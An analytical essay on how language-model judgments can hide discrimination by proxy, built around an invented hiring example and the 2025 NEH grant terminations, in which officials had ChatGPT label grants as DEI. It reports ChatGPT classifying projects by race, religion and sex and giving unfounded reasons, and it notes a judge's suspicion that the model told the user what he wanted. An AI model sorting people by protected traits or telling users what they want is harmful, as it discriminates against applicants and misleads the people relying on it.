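# How Language Model Judgments Can Hide Discrimination by Proxy

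## Keyword rules, model judgments and the claim that one hides what the other shows

Discrimination by proxy is unequal treatment of people through a feature that stands in for a legally protected trait, as when a lender rejects applicants from a certain postcode in order to avoid lending to people of a certain race. The usual way to catch it has been to find the feature in someone's instructions and ask why it was there. Organisations now hand many sorting decisions to language models, programs that have learned from large amounts of text to answer written requests, or prompts. The instructions for such a decision may reveal little about how it was made. In 2025 US officials used both a list of words and ChatGPT on the same humanities grants, which gives a real case for comparing the two methods.

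A protected trait is a characteristic that the law restricts as a basis for decisions. Protected traits vary by statute. According to Swisher's *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US employment statute, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, the Fair Housing Act adds familial status, and a separate act covers disability. Other laws protect age, genetic history and military service.

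Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, and in US law the plaintiff generally has to prove intent. UNC School of Government's *Anti-Discrimination Law Under the Second Trump Administration* (2025) gives the example of an employer who says he doesn't like women in the workplace and will hire a man. Disparate impact means unjustified harm to a protected group from a practice that is neutral on its face, and it can be unlawful even without intent. An example is a strength test that most women fail, used for a job that needs no strength. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to make enforcing disparate impact law a low priority, as Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of Discrimination* (2025) reports.

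### What each method leaves on the record

A keyword rule selects cases only by whether listed words appear in them. Anyone with the list and the applications can therefore rerun the rule, even by hand, and get the same result each time. The rule is also crude, since "forklift experience" and "no forklift experience" both contain the word "forklift".

An organisation can save the prompt, the case text and the model version behind a model judgment, but it cannot save the rule, because nobody wrote one. An employer can ask a language model for the "best" candidates without defining "best", whereas older predictive software required users to define it. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that an employer who wants a computer to find the "best" candidates must first turn "best" into something measurable.

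Running the judgment again may not produce the same output. A model picks each word from a set of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely word, which should make the output repeatable. But Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which an open model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens (words or pieces of words), after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

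The texts differed because the server's traffic varied. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the batch size changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order gives a slightly different sum. All 1,000 texts were identical when software fixed the order, but hosted services still don't guarantee this, according to *GYROval* (2026). The effect on a plain yes or no is smaller than the figure of 80 suggests, because rounding can flip only a nearly tied decision. If the model writes out its reasoning first, though, one changed word early on can affect the answer.

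Changes in wording and layout have a larger effect. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, presented the same qualifications in different styles and structures. Llama-3.1-8B reversed 29.6% of its choices between matched candidates, and Mistral-7B reversed 41.4%. Both models are small and by now old, but larger models are sensitive to the order in which candidates appear. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, gave four recent open-weight models pairs of résumés, and all four picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, tested 20 models on choices such as promotions and loans and found the opposite tendency, with the models choosing the first-listed candidate 57.2% of the time.

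The form of the question matters too. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, the average score one model gave it fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100. When they asked the same model only whether to shortlist the candidate, it recommended shortlisting both versions every time. Judgments may also vary between models. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three models reached different final judgments on 39% of résumés.

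None of this is discrimination in itself, but a rejected applicant who resubmits her case and is accepted learns little about why she was rejected the first time.

### Ten applications, sorted twice

In an invented case, a warehouse manager is hiring a shift lead and receives ten short applications. She first uses a keyword rule that rejects any application containing "career break" or "part-time". Then she gives each application to a model with the prompt "Is this a good fit?"

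| | Application | Word list | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Led a night shift of twelve for three years | keep | yes |
| 2 | Two years at a depot, forklift licence, back last year from a career break | reject | yes |
| 3 | Stock control at a supermarket; captains a women's rugby team | keep | no |
| 4 | Six years driving forklifts, has never led a team | keep | yes |
| 5 | Supervised a loading dock, then took a career break to raise two children | reject | no |
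| 6 | Runs forty volunteers at a mosque food bank | keep | no |
| 7 | Army logistics corporal | keep | yes |
| 8 | School leaver, keen to learn | keep | no |
| 9 | Managed deliveries for a bakery; wants part-time hours | reject | yes |
| 10 | Assistant shift lead for a year after a career break | reject | yes |

An outsider who obtains the list can see exactly why applicants 2, 5, 9 and 10 were rejected. The list is a bad one, since it accepts a school leaver and rejects an assistant shift lead. Women take more career breaks than men, so the manager may have included "career break" to avoid hiring mothers, or she may have wanted recent experience and worded it badly. The list doesn't show which, but a lawyer who has it can ask her why she included the phrase and measure its effect over a thousand applications.

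The other record consists of a prompt, ten answers and, if the manager asked for them, ten short reasons. Suppose the reason given for applications 3, 5 and 6 is "limited recent leadership experience". Those three mention a women's team, children and a mosque, which looks suspicious but proves very little, because the stated reason could be true. Captaining a team is not managing staff, the loading dock job was some years ago, and volunteers are not employees. Application 4 got a yes with no leadership experience, which counts against the stated reason, but Roy and colleagues found that models' decisions and justifications often diverge, so the mismatch does not prove discrimination either. To investigate further, the outsider would have to resubmit application 3 without the word "women's" many times, using the same prompt and the same version of the model, but the employer may not have kept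 the prompt and the supplier may have withdrawn that version.

### The laundering claim

Institutions, Rozado writes, could use AI "as cover for discriminatory practices while avoiding accountability". As an argument the worry has four premises:

1. Anyone who reads a written rule can see its criterion.
2. A model can rely on a protected trait without any visible sign of it.
3. The available tests may miss that reliance.
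4. Legal liability often depends on showing it.

An organisation that passes a decision through a model can hide discrimination that a written rule would have exposed. Laundering is a name for doing this so that reliance on a protected trait no longer shows, or so that people blame the model.

The conclusion is only about what can happen, which is all the premises support. Premises 2 to 4 support the claim that models shield discrimination, while premise 1 supports only the comparison with written rules. Someone who rejects premise 1 can still believe that models shield discrimination, though no better than the old methods did.

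Premise 2 has wide support among civil rights groups. *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, argues that trade secrecy and complexity can make it "exceedingly difficult, if not impossible" to discover when an algorithm treats people differently because of who they are. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) point out in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that even an insurer with inside access may know which facts about a customer raised the price but not why they did.

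The standard illustration of premise 4 is the case of Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, who applied for more than a hundred jobs through the software company Workday's screening platform and got none of them. The court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, and Swisher concludes that an algorithm has no intent to prove. Mobley's disparate impact claims survived and were still pending when Swisher wrote, so premise 4 needs the word "often". The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights puts its hopes in disparate impact claims.

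### Concealment, carelessness and bad luck

The claim covers both deliberate concealment and careless delegation, which differ greatly in fault. In deliberate concealment, the warehouse manager wants no mothers on the shift, knows not to write that down, and tries different prompts until she gets the answers she wants. This is ordinary disparate treatment carried out through a model, and the difficulty is proving it. In careless delegation, she has no wish to exclude mothers, but she types the question, acts on the answers and never checks who was rejected.

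An employer may also use a skewed model honestly and take sensible precautions that don't remove the skew. When Rozado had models choose between a man and a woman for something desirable, they picked the woman 56.4% of the time. When he deleted the line stating each candidate's gender but left the names in, the figure fell only to 54.1%, so an employer who had deleted that line would have kept most of the skew.

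All of these managers could end up with the same ten answers. "Laundering" is a harsh word for what the honest manager did, but the argument does not depend on anyone having wanted to conceal anything.

In that respect it is broader than masking, a term from *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) that covers only deliberate discrimination. An employer who masks looks for reliable but unobvious proxies for a forbidden trait and bases hiring decisions on them to hide the prejudice. Barocas and Selbst thought masking was the lesser problem because most employment discrimination is already hard to prove, so a prejudiced employer would gain little from such a complex and costly method. That was reasonable in 2015, when the method required a dataset and people who could mine it. A prompt takes a minute to write, so the argument about cost is now much weaker, but most employment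 discrimination is still hard to prove even when employers don't mask it.

Fairwashing concerns the explanation of a decision. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, define it as promoting the false perception that a model respects some ethical values, and they wrote a program, LaundryML, to demonstrate it. The program takes an unfair model whose workings are secret and searches for short lists of if-then rules that give nearly the same answers but look fairer. It looks for lists with a low value of

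(1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λ × K

where error is the share of people on whom the list and the model disagree, unfairness is the gap between the two groups' acceptance rates, K is the length of the list, and β and λ set how much weight fairness and brevity get. Suppose a model accepts 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a gap of 30 points. A rule list that drops ten of those men and adds ten women agrees with the model on 180 people out of 200 and has a gap of 10 points. The company shows the auditor the list. On US census data about income and Florida data about reoffending, Aïvodji and colleagues found lists that stayed close to the unfair model and were considerably less unfair. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, later showed that a list built to excuse decisions about one set of people could also excuse decisions about others, and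 concluded that detection would be difficult in practice.

Fairwashing also works on single decisions. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favours one demographic group and tells a rejected applicant that twice the income would have secured the loan. Laundering doesn't need a false explanation, because a bare "no" is enough. But fairwashing exposes a gap in premise 1, because the false explanation is itself a written rule, and reading a rule reveals the criterion only if that rule made the decision.

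### Coded words and private discretion

Written words can also be code. Area Temps, an Ohio agency, paid $650,000 to settle allegations that it recorded young white men as "hockey player", young Black women as "chocolate cupcake" and women generally as "small hands", according to ABA Journal's *Temp Agency Pays $650K to Settle EEOC Suit*. Time reported a $2 million settlement by Interplace, a Los Angeles agency with a more elaborate set of signals, and Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) lists a case about secret phrases that settled in September 2024. Sometimes nobody can tell whether a phrase is code. The Employer Handbook's *EEOC* mentions a federal appeals court's view that firing someone who isn't a "good fit" is not necessarily a coded phrase for discrimination, which makes it harder to draw strong conclusions from the warehouse manager's prompt.

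The same commentator thinks such codes are generally not hard to crack. That may be too optimistic, because settlements record only the codes that somebody cracked. Still, a code is easier to expose than a model's bias against an applicant, because any of the people who agreed on the code can reveal it, while there may be no one who knows about the bias.

A more damaging objection is that few employers ever sorted applications by word list. Most had someone read them and decide, and that person left less of a record than a prompt does. The case of St George's Hospital Medical School in London shows how such discretion could hide discrimination. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, a staff member, Geoffrey Franglen, wrote a program to choose applicants for interview, partly in the hope of removing inconsistencies in how staff did it. He worked from past admissions data, and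 the school used the program for first screening once it matched the human panel's choices 90–95% of the time (AI Incident Database, *Incident 43*). In December 1986 two lecturers, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, reported to the Commission for Racial Equality that the program discriminated against women and people with non-European names. Collier (2020), in *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls learning that it weighted scores much more heavily against "non Caucasian" applicants than against women. He also recalls that Franglen replied "It used to be worse" when he confronted him.

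The panel had presumably been making much the same choices before the program existed, but a colleague could read its preference only after Franglen had turned it into numbers. Even a readable rule exposes discrimination only if someone who reads it objects. The program ran for about four years, and one man at the school confirmed to Collier that he had known of it and its implications for years.

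Premise 1 therefore holds for a word list that an outsider can obtain, whose words mean what they seem to mean, and which determined the decision. It gives no reason to prefer a recruiter's private judgment to a model's. The model may even be preferable, because an investigator with access can give it the same application a thousand times with one word changed, which would be impractical with a recruiter.

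## The humanities grant terminations, where a keyword list and ChatGPT were used together

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is the US federal agency that funds books, archives, exhibitions and documentaries about history, literature and philosophy. In the first days of April 2025, the government notified more than 1,400 NEH grantees that it had cancelled their awards, worth over $100 million in total. Three scholarly associations, including the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), sued, along with the Authors Guild and seven individual grantees.

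Trial judge Colleen McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on 7 May 2026 in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*. She held that the officials who chose which grants to terminate had no legal power to do so, that they had violated the First Amendment by punishing viewpoints, and that they had sorted projects by race, religion, sex and other protected traits. The evidence for all three holdings came largely from the officials' own emails, spreadsheets and testimony.

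### From staff ratings to termination notices

Executive orders in January 2025 required federal agencies to end grants connected with "gender ideology", environmental justice, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff rated each grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "not applicable" for its connection with these subjects. The ratings alone did not cancel any grants, and the agency had rarely cancelled grants before. Adam Wolfson, a senior official, could recall only "a couple" of terminations in roughly two decades, and those involved grantees who had broken the terms of their awards.

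On 12 March 2025, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the president's office, met the agency's leaders. Both men were in their twenties, and neither had previously worked in government, run a grant programme or judged a humanities project. Fox had already begun searching grant descriptions for words he kept in a spreadsheet tab labelled "Detection Codes", including "Tribal", "Indigenous", "Immigrants", "BIPOC" (Black, Indigenous, People of Color), "Gay", "Equality", "Citizenship" and "Melting Pot". He sorted the grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", labels he later admitted were subjective. The "craziest" included a virtual-reality tour of Mesa Verde guided by the voices of Native American descendant communities and a book about HIV/AIDS activism in prisons.

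Fox then used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated "not applicable". He gave it each project's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and add a brief explanation, in under 120 characters total. He did not define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh opened the grant applications.

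Fox pasted ChatGPT's explanations word for word into his spreadsheets as "DEI Rationales", merged them with the staff ratings, and sent the lists to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman. On 1 April McDonald asked him to spare the grants whose rationales clearly showed no DEI component, but wrote in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused, and Fox sent the termination notices himself from an email account outside the agency, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

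About 1,477 grants were listed for cancellation. Only about 40 awards from the Biden years survived, most of them archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. According to McMahon, 1,057 grantees lost their funding solely because of the DEI label. The others had no such label and lost theirs because the previous administration had made the award.

### What the words caught and what ChatGPT added

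Fox's list mixes the names of groups with the names of ideas. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* points out that the officials ran no similar searches for "white", "Caucasian" or "heterosexual". The list would also make predictable mistakes. "Native" would catch a project on native speakers of Welsh and, if the search matched strings of letters instead of whole words, any project described as "imaginative".

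None of the words McMahon quotes from the list refers to religion or women, but she quotes only some of the words, and the others may do so. Several of the cancellations that troubled her most concerned Jewish women, and for these she quotes ChatGPT's reasons. It labelled a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust as DEI because the film dealt with gender-based violence and would amplify "marginalized voices". ChatGPT therefore appears to have extended the sorting to traits that Fox had not written down.

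The table compares some of ChatGPT's answers with the words on the list. It relies on the parts of the list and of each project description that appear in McMahon's opinion.

| Project | Word from the list in the description | ChatGPT's answer | Reason, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union | none | yes | explores Jewish writers' engagement with the Holocaust |
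| Discussions about Chinese American veterans | none | yes | recognises Chinese American veterans' contributions |
| War literature for veterans in West Texas | none | no | focuses on veterans |
| Whale skeleton display at a whaling museum | none, though "inclusive" is close to "inclusion" | yes | creates an inclusive experience |
| Education at a museum of ornamental metalwork | none | yes | promotes inclusivity in the field |
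| History of plastics and city building codes | none | yes | the industry influenced municipal officials |
| Edition of surviving Roman laws | none | yes | adds to understanding of Roman history and law |

The last four projects have no link to any protected trait. In the whaling museum's case, ChatGPT seems to have based its answer on an adjective that grant writers use by habit. The answer about plastics is harder to explain, because the reason only summarises the project and adds the tag "#DEI". McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had guessed what Fox wanted and supplied it. A simpler explanation is that the words "at all" make a yes likely for almost anything, particularly when nobody has defined DEI.

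Mistakes like these could help a defendant. The cancelled grants covered Roman law and old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra as well as the history of slavery, so someone who saw only the list would have trouble inferring that race had affected any of the decisions. The government did not make this defense, but an employer whose rejections included similar mistakes might.

Fox's keyword list also left room for judgment. Repeating the search won't show why Fox thought one match "crazy" and another only "bad". At his deposition, McDonald could not explain why a grant for new entries in an encyclopedia of Virginia was kept when others that mentioned inclusiveness were terminated. The use of ChatGPT left a prompt, an answer and a written reason for each project, a fuller record than Fox and Cavanaugh kept of their own choices.

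The ChatGPT record has gaps too. McMahon does not name the version Fox used, so an exact rerun is probably impossible. She also does not give separate counts for the word list, the staff ratings and ChatGPT. She describes the ChatGPT review as a search among the grants rated "not applicable". Yet she cites 1,162 rows of queries, nearly as many as the 1,295 Biden-era grants on a list that Cavanaugh had sent McDonald. The methods must have overlapped considerably, and the figure of 1,057 covers the whole process.

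### Two projects about veterans

The WWII Chinese American GI Project had a grant for discussions about Chinese American veterans of wars from the Second World War to Afghanistan. Another grant was for veterans and serving soldiers to read war-themed novels, comics and poems, with separate sessions for the West Texas community. ChatGPT labelled the Chinese American project DEI because it would "uplift and recognize" the veterans' contributions, but labelled the West Texas project not DEI because it "focuses on veterans". McMahon concluded that the projects were treated differently because one was going to explore the experience of Asian Americans, not because of waste or the merit of anyone's service.

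The comparison is a loose test of what ChatGPT was responding to. One group was going to honour its members' service and the other was going to read books, so the descriptions differed in more than ethnicity. A proper paired test changes only the signal of the trait, which here would have meant resubmitting the GI Project's own description with the word "Chinese" removed. That would have taken almost no effort, but McMahon reports no such test. She used the pair only to answer the government's claim that the cancellations were at least a rational way to reduce waste, and a close resemblance was enough for that purpose.

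ChatGPT's answer about the whaling museum was a malfunction, but its answer about the Chinese American veterans was arguably correct, since most people would think a project honouring an ethnic minority is closer to DEI than a reading group is. That makes matters worse for Fox, because it means his question sorted projects by the ethnicity of their subjects when it was working as intended.

### The government blames ChatGPT

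The government argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. Its brief said Fox had used the program only to bring out context in the descriptions and to "inform DEI rationale". McMahon compared this argument to the excuse always given by the comedian Flip Wilson's character Geraldine Jones, "The devil made me do it". McMahon added that lawyers whom judges have punished for filing citations invented by AI could have made the same excuse.

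McMahon held that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications in its official actions, they are the government's own for constitutional purposes. She relied on the fact that officials picked the tool, wrote the prompt, set the criterion and then copied ChatGPT's answers into the lists that decided which grants would end. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could identify any grant for which he had read ChatGPT's reason, disagreed with it and let the money continue. He also said he had done nothing to make sure that ChatGPT's interpretation of DEI would not discriminate by race.

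The holding rules out the crudest form of laundering, in which an official relies on the output and then disowns it. How far it extends beyond that is less clear. Fox had adopted the answers wholesale and then defended several of them under oath. An official who read every answer and overruled one in ten could more plausibly claim to have decided independently, although the answers he accepted would presumably still be attributed to him.

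### Explicit classification

McMahon lists three ways a government can violate equal protection: expressly classifying people by race, applying a neutral policy in an intentionally discriminatory manner, or adopting a policy that has both a discriminatory purpose and a disparate impact. Plaintiffs who challenge a neutral policy have to prove discriminatory intent. When the government expressly classifies by race, courts apply strict scrutiny whatever its motives, so the classification has to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The same test applies to ethnicity, national origin and religion. A classification by sex has to be substantially related to an important objective, and the federal appeals court for New York also applies a heightened test to sexual orientation.

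The government argued that it had not classified anything by protected traits, so the court should ask only whether the cancellations were rational. If McMahon had agreed that there was no such classification, the plaintiffs would have had to prove discrimination by proxy, by showing that "DEI" stood in for race, sex or religion and that officials used it for that reason. That would have been hard, because DEI is also a set of policies and opinions, and an administration can dislike those without wanting to harm anyone for their race.

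McMahon did not need the theory because the protected traits were written down explicitly. Fox searched every grant description for a list of keywords that included "Indigenous", "Immigrant" and "Gay". McMahon also found hundreds of instances in which ChatGPT's stated reason made clear that it had answered yes solely because the project involved a particular race, sex or other protected trait. One reason read, in full, "The book explores a Black-led project." Fox agreed with such reasons when lawyers asked him about them. ChatGPT had labelled a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an atrocity against Black people during Reconstruction, as DEI because the event "significantly impacted Black civil rights". When asked why that would be DEI, Fox replied, "It's focused on a singular race."

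This argument depends heavily on the ruling that adopted output belongs to the government. Fox's prompt named no protected trait. The traits appear in ChatGPT's answers, which count as an explicit classification by the government only if they are the government's words. If the court had treated ChatGPT as a separate actor, the findings about religion and sex would have depended almost entirely on Fox's deposition testimony. The court also didn't need to ask whether the written reasons had actually produced each yes, because Fox had adopted them either way. Because McMahon found an explicit classification, she never had to decide whether someone who delegates a judgment to a model has a discriminatory purpose.

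She also pointed to the outcomes. The surviving grants included projects on Victorian poets and German and British philosophers, while the government cancelled grants involving countries in Africa, Asia and South America and apparently every grant about Indigenous Americans. Taken alone, this pattern is weaker evidence than it sounds, because so few grants survived. If 50 grants had been about Indigenous Americans, and officials had picked the 40 survivors at random from about 1,500, there would have been roughly a one in four chance that all 50 would be cancelled. The words on the list and in the rationales are much stronger evidence.

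The First Amendment ruling covers the whaling museum, but the equal protection ruling does not, because the museum's grant wasn't cancelled over anyone's race or religion. Under the First Amendment ruling, it is enough that officials cancelled the grant because they believed it expressed a disfavoured view, whatever the grantee's actual views.

### Twenty-seven documents

For most of a year, very few people outside DOGE knew how the officials had chosen the grants. The standard notice to grantees said their projects no longer served the agency's needs and priorities and the money was going to the president's agenda. It did not mention DEI, a word list or ChatGPT. The agency's chief information officer wrote to one grantee that staff like himself "didn't realize it was happening".

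McDonald, whose name was on the notices, also did not know that ChatGPT had written the "DEI Rationale" column he read. He testified that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel. When lawyers showed him the reason given for a project to digitise antique flap books, he said that it "mischaracterizes the grant". Knowing where the reasons came from might not have saved any grants, since Fox and Cavanaugh ignored the objections he did make, but he could then have objected to the method as a whole.

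The court went longer without knowing how grants had been chosen for termination. In July 2025 McMahon ordered a temporary halt to the terminations because they probably violated the First Amendment. At that point she had no detailed evidence about DOGE's role and none about ChatGPT, and she found that the plaintiffs had not yet shown that DOGE probably exceeded its powers. The government then produced its administrative record, the file that is supposed to contain everything the decision-makers considered. It held 27 documents, all from the NEH. McMahon found nothing in it about the criteria for choosing grants, who had applied them, or any use of keyword screening or AI.

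According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, the government insisted that it did not have to go beyond that record and allegedly refused to search DOGE's files. The court ordered it to search them on 18 December 2025. The government eventually produced about 3,700 more documents. In February 2026, after the plaintiffs reported a missed deadline, McMahon wrote on their motion, "Produce the documents now." In March, ACLS (2026) announced that the documents had revealed a "flawed ChatGPT process".

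The associations sued in May 2025, but because of the delay they did not add an equal protection claim until 2026, after discovery, the stage at which each side has to hand over evidence. Until then they could argue that the government was punishing ideas, but they had little evidence that it was sorting projects by race or sex.

However, the evidence was hidden because the government controlled its own files, not because Fox used a model. A handwritten memo would have been hidden equally well. Fox's word list and his prompts were both missing from the 27 documents, and three national scholarly associations and a guild of authors needed the same judge's order to get both. Once the files arrived, the ChatGPT material revealed at least as much as the list.

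McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh had used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and some of their messages were lost. The associations asked the court to penalise the government for the loss. McMahon refused because the plaintiffs had won without the messages, so the loss had not harmed them, and because they had not proved that anyone deleted messages to keep them out of the lawsuit. Her decision would have been much harder if the spreadsheets had also disappeared.

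### Subjects and grantees

Equal protection is a right of persons, but the traits in this case were those of the people the projects were about, not the grantees. A grantee translating Anne de Graville, a French Renaissance poet, lost funding because ChatGPT connected the poet with women's movements, not because of the translator's own sex. Some grantees may have shared a trait with their subjects, but neither Fox nor ChatGPT checked.

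McMahon spends little time explaining why sorting projects by whether they concern Black people amounts to sorting grant recipients by race, and she treats the step as obvious. An appeals court might disagree and say that the officials classified topics, that a historian of any race who proposed the same book would also have lost the grant, and that the proper complaint is therefore about free speech.

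A reasonable answer is that the law sometimes protects people who suffer because of someone else's race. In *Palmore v. Sidoti*, which McMahon cites on another point, a white mother lost custody of her child after she married a Black man, and the Supreme Court reversed the decision. But a marriage is a closer tie than a research topic, so the analogy may not hold. This problem would rarely arise in hiring or lending, where the trait at issue is normally the applicant's own.

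### If Fox had asked only for yes or no

The discrimination was also unusually easy to prove. Fox asked ChatGPT for reasons, although he had no legal duty to, and he kept them. The traits appeared in those reasons, and he later endorsed several of the reasons under oath. Officials kept their method out of sight, but the government was open about the policy behind the terminations. An executive order required an end to DEI grants, DOGE announced the cancellations on social media, and the government's lawyers told the court they did not dispute that grants had ended because of a perceived relation to DEI.

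If Fox had not asked ChatGPT for explanations, his spreadsheet would have held more than a thousand descriptions with only "yes" or "no" beside them, in answer to a question about a term he had not defined. The plaintiffs would still have had the word list, which is strong evidence about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation. For religion and sex, they would have had to argue from the pattern of answers, which Roman law and the whaling museum would have complicated, or hope that Fox would testify as candidly as he did. Applicants rejected by an employer who asks a model only for a yes or no, and who has no word list, are in a worse position because they have neither explanations nor a list to use as evidence.

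So the case is poor evidence that models expose discrimination in general. It does show that a model asked to give its reasons can leave a fuller record than the officials using it would have left on their own. But the officials could easily have avoided leaving that record by omitting the few words at the end of the prompt that requested an explanation.

### The appeal

McMahon declared the terminations unlawful, ordered the government to withdraw the notices and barred it from cancelling the same grants again on similar grounds. She did not order it to pay. Claims for money under a government contract generally belong in a different court, the Court of Federal Claims, and she left any such claims to be resolved separately.

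The case is now before the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. As of November 2026, that court was still considering whether the terminations violated equal protection, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center. This appeal is separate from the one ACLS brought in August 2025 over claims that McMahon had dismissed.

The Second Circuit could uphold the result without deciding the question about protected traits, because the First Amendment holding and the finding that DOGE lacked authority are each enough to support it. It could also decide that the suit belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. The government argued this in the trial court, relying on two emergency orders in which the Supreme Court had sided with it, at least in part, over other cancelled grants. McMahon distinguished those orders because the plaintiffs in her case were asserting constitutional rights and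 were not asking for payment. If the Second Circuit disagrees, it could vacate her ruling on ChatGPT without deciding whether it was right.

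## Discriminatory purpose when the decision is delegated to a model

McMahon had the protected traits in writing, so she did not have to decide what Fox wanted. Most people who sort applications with a model will not leave such clear evidence. Where the law requires intent, a rejected applicant has to prove why someone acted as they did, and the person who typed the prompt may have only wanted to save time.

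### What courts mean by purpose

Explicit classification, in which a rule names a trait such as race, is the most direct of the three ways a government can violate equal protection. Courts treat a neutrally worded rule the same way if its wording is an obvious pretext. For example, Oklahoma once excused from its literacy test anyone whose ancestors could vote at the start of 1866, when very few Black Americans could. The exemption never mentioned race, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 1915.

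Officials can also apply a neutral rule unequally. In the 1880s, San Francisco required anyone running a laundry in a wooden building to get permission from its board of supervisors. The board refused about 200 Chinese applicants but allowed about 80 people who were not Chinese to run laundries. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the Supreme Court found no explanation for this except hostility to the Chinese.

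The remaining way to discriminate is to adopt a neutral rule with unequal effects for a discriminatory purpose, which is usually the hardest to prove. The police department in Washington, D.C., gave applicants a test that white people passed at a higher rate than Black people. The Supreme Court upheld the test in *Washington v. Davis* (1976). Justice Byron White wrote for the Court that an unequal effect alone does not make an official act unconstitutional, but that courts can often infer a discriminatory purpose from "the totality of the relevant facts", including the effect. A year later, the Court heard a case against Arlington Heights, a Chicago suburb that had refused to rezone land for subsidised housing. The Court listed evidence that might reveal a discriminatory purpose, such as the events leading up to a decision, departures from normal procedure, and what officials said and wrote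 at the time. The suburb won because only the effect of its decision suggested a racial purpose.

In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a policy has a discriminatory purpose only if it was chosen at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. Massachusetts gave veterans who passed a civil service exam absolute priority for state jobs, and over 98% of its veterans were men. On each of 50 sample hiring lists, at least one woman had lost her place to a veteran with a lower score. The Court accepted that legislators must have foreseen this effect, but found that Massachusetts had wanted to reward veterans. In a footnote, it said that an inevitable effect can support a strong inference of purpose, but that an inference is "a working tool, not a synonym for proof". Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, would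 have required the state to prove that sex played no part in its choice of policy when the foreseeable effect on women was so disproportionate.

Massachusetts won *Feeney* partly because it could name its criterion, veteran status. The Court said that an effect with no plausible neutral explanation would itself signal that a rule was not neutral. An agency that asks a model "Is this a good fit?" has no such criterion to point to, which in principle should count against it. In practice, the agency will answer that it wanted good applicants, and the fact that it also rejected men will help its case. Justice John Paul Stevens was persuaded that Massachusetts had not intended to favor men over women largely because the preference disadvantaged 1,867,000 men as well as 2,954,000 women.

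### Pretext in employment cases

Private employers answer to statutes such as Title VII instead of the Constitution. They rarely admit a discriminatory motive, so courts let applicants prove one indirectly, usually by the steps in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). The applicant shows that she was qualified and that the employer rejected her and kept looking. The employer must then offer a legitimate reason. She can still win by proving that this reason is a pretext, meaning a false reason that hides a discriminatory one. Good evidence of pretext would be that the employer hired a man despite the same weakness it cited in rejecting her, or that it changed its explanation between the rejection letter and the trial. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a jury that disbelieves the employer's reason may infer discrimination but doesn't have to.

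The warehouse manager's ten applications contain evidence of this sort. The model rejected the captain of a women's rugby team, supposedly for limited leadership experience, and accepted a forklift driver who had never led a team. If the manager had made up that reason herself, a jury could conclude that she was lying and ask whether she was hiding a discriminatory motive. But she copied it from the model and may have believed it, and a false reason is evidence of a bad motive only if the person giving it knows it is false.

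The manager could also say truthfully that she followed the model's answer, and nobody could expose that as a lie. The applicant's best reply is that this isn't a reason at all, because the Court has required employers to be reasonably specific and a judge learns nothing about the applicant from the fact that software rejected them. If the judge agrees, the manager may lose because the model's opacity leaves her unable to explain her own decision. Employers can prepare for this, though, by rereading the application for a weakness to cite, since almost any application has one.

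### Four prompts

Suppose four managers each ask a model to help choose a shift lead, and the model recommends mostly men to all of them.

| Prompt | What the manager knows | Evidence it leaves | What an applicant must still prove | Claim of intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rank these applicants. Prefer men." | Not important | The prompt | That the manager used the ranking | Strong |
| "Rank these applicants. Prefer people with no commitments at home." | What she means by the phrase | The phrase, and anything that explains it | That she meant women, or mothers | Depends on the other evidence |
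| "Is this a good fit?" | Last month the model rejected most of the women | The prompt, and the report that told her | That she kept using the model because of this | Doubtful |
| "Is this a good fit?" | Nothing about the results | The prompt and the answers | That anyone had a discriminatory purpose | Very weak |

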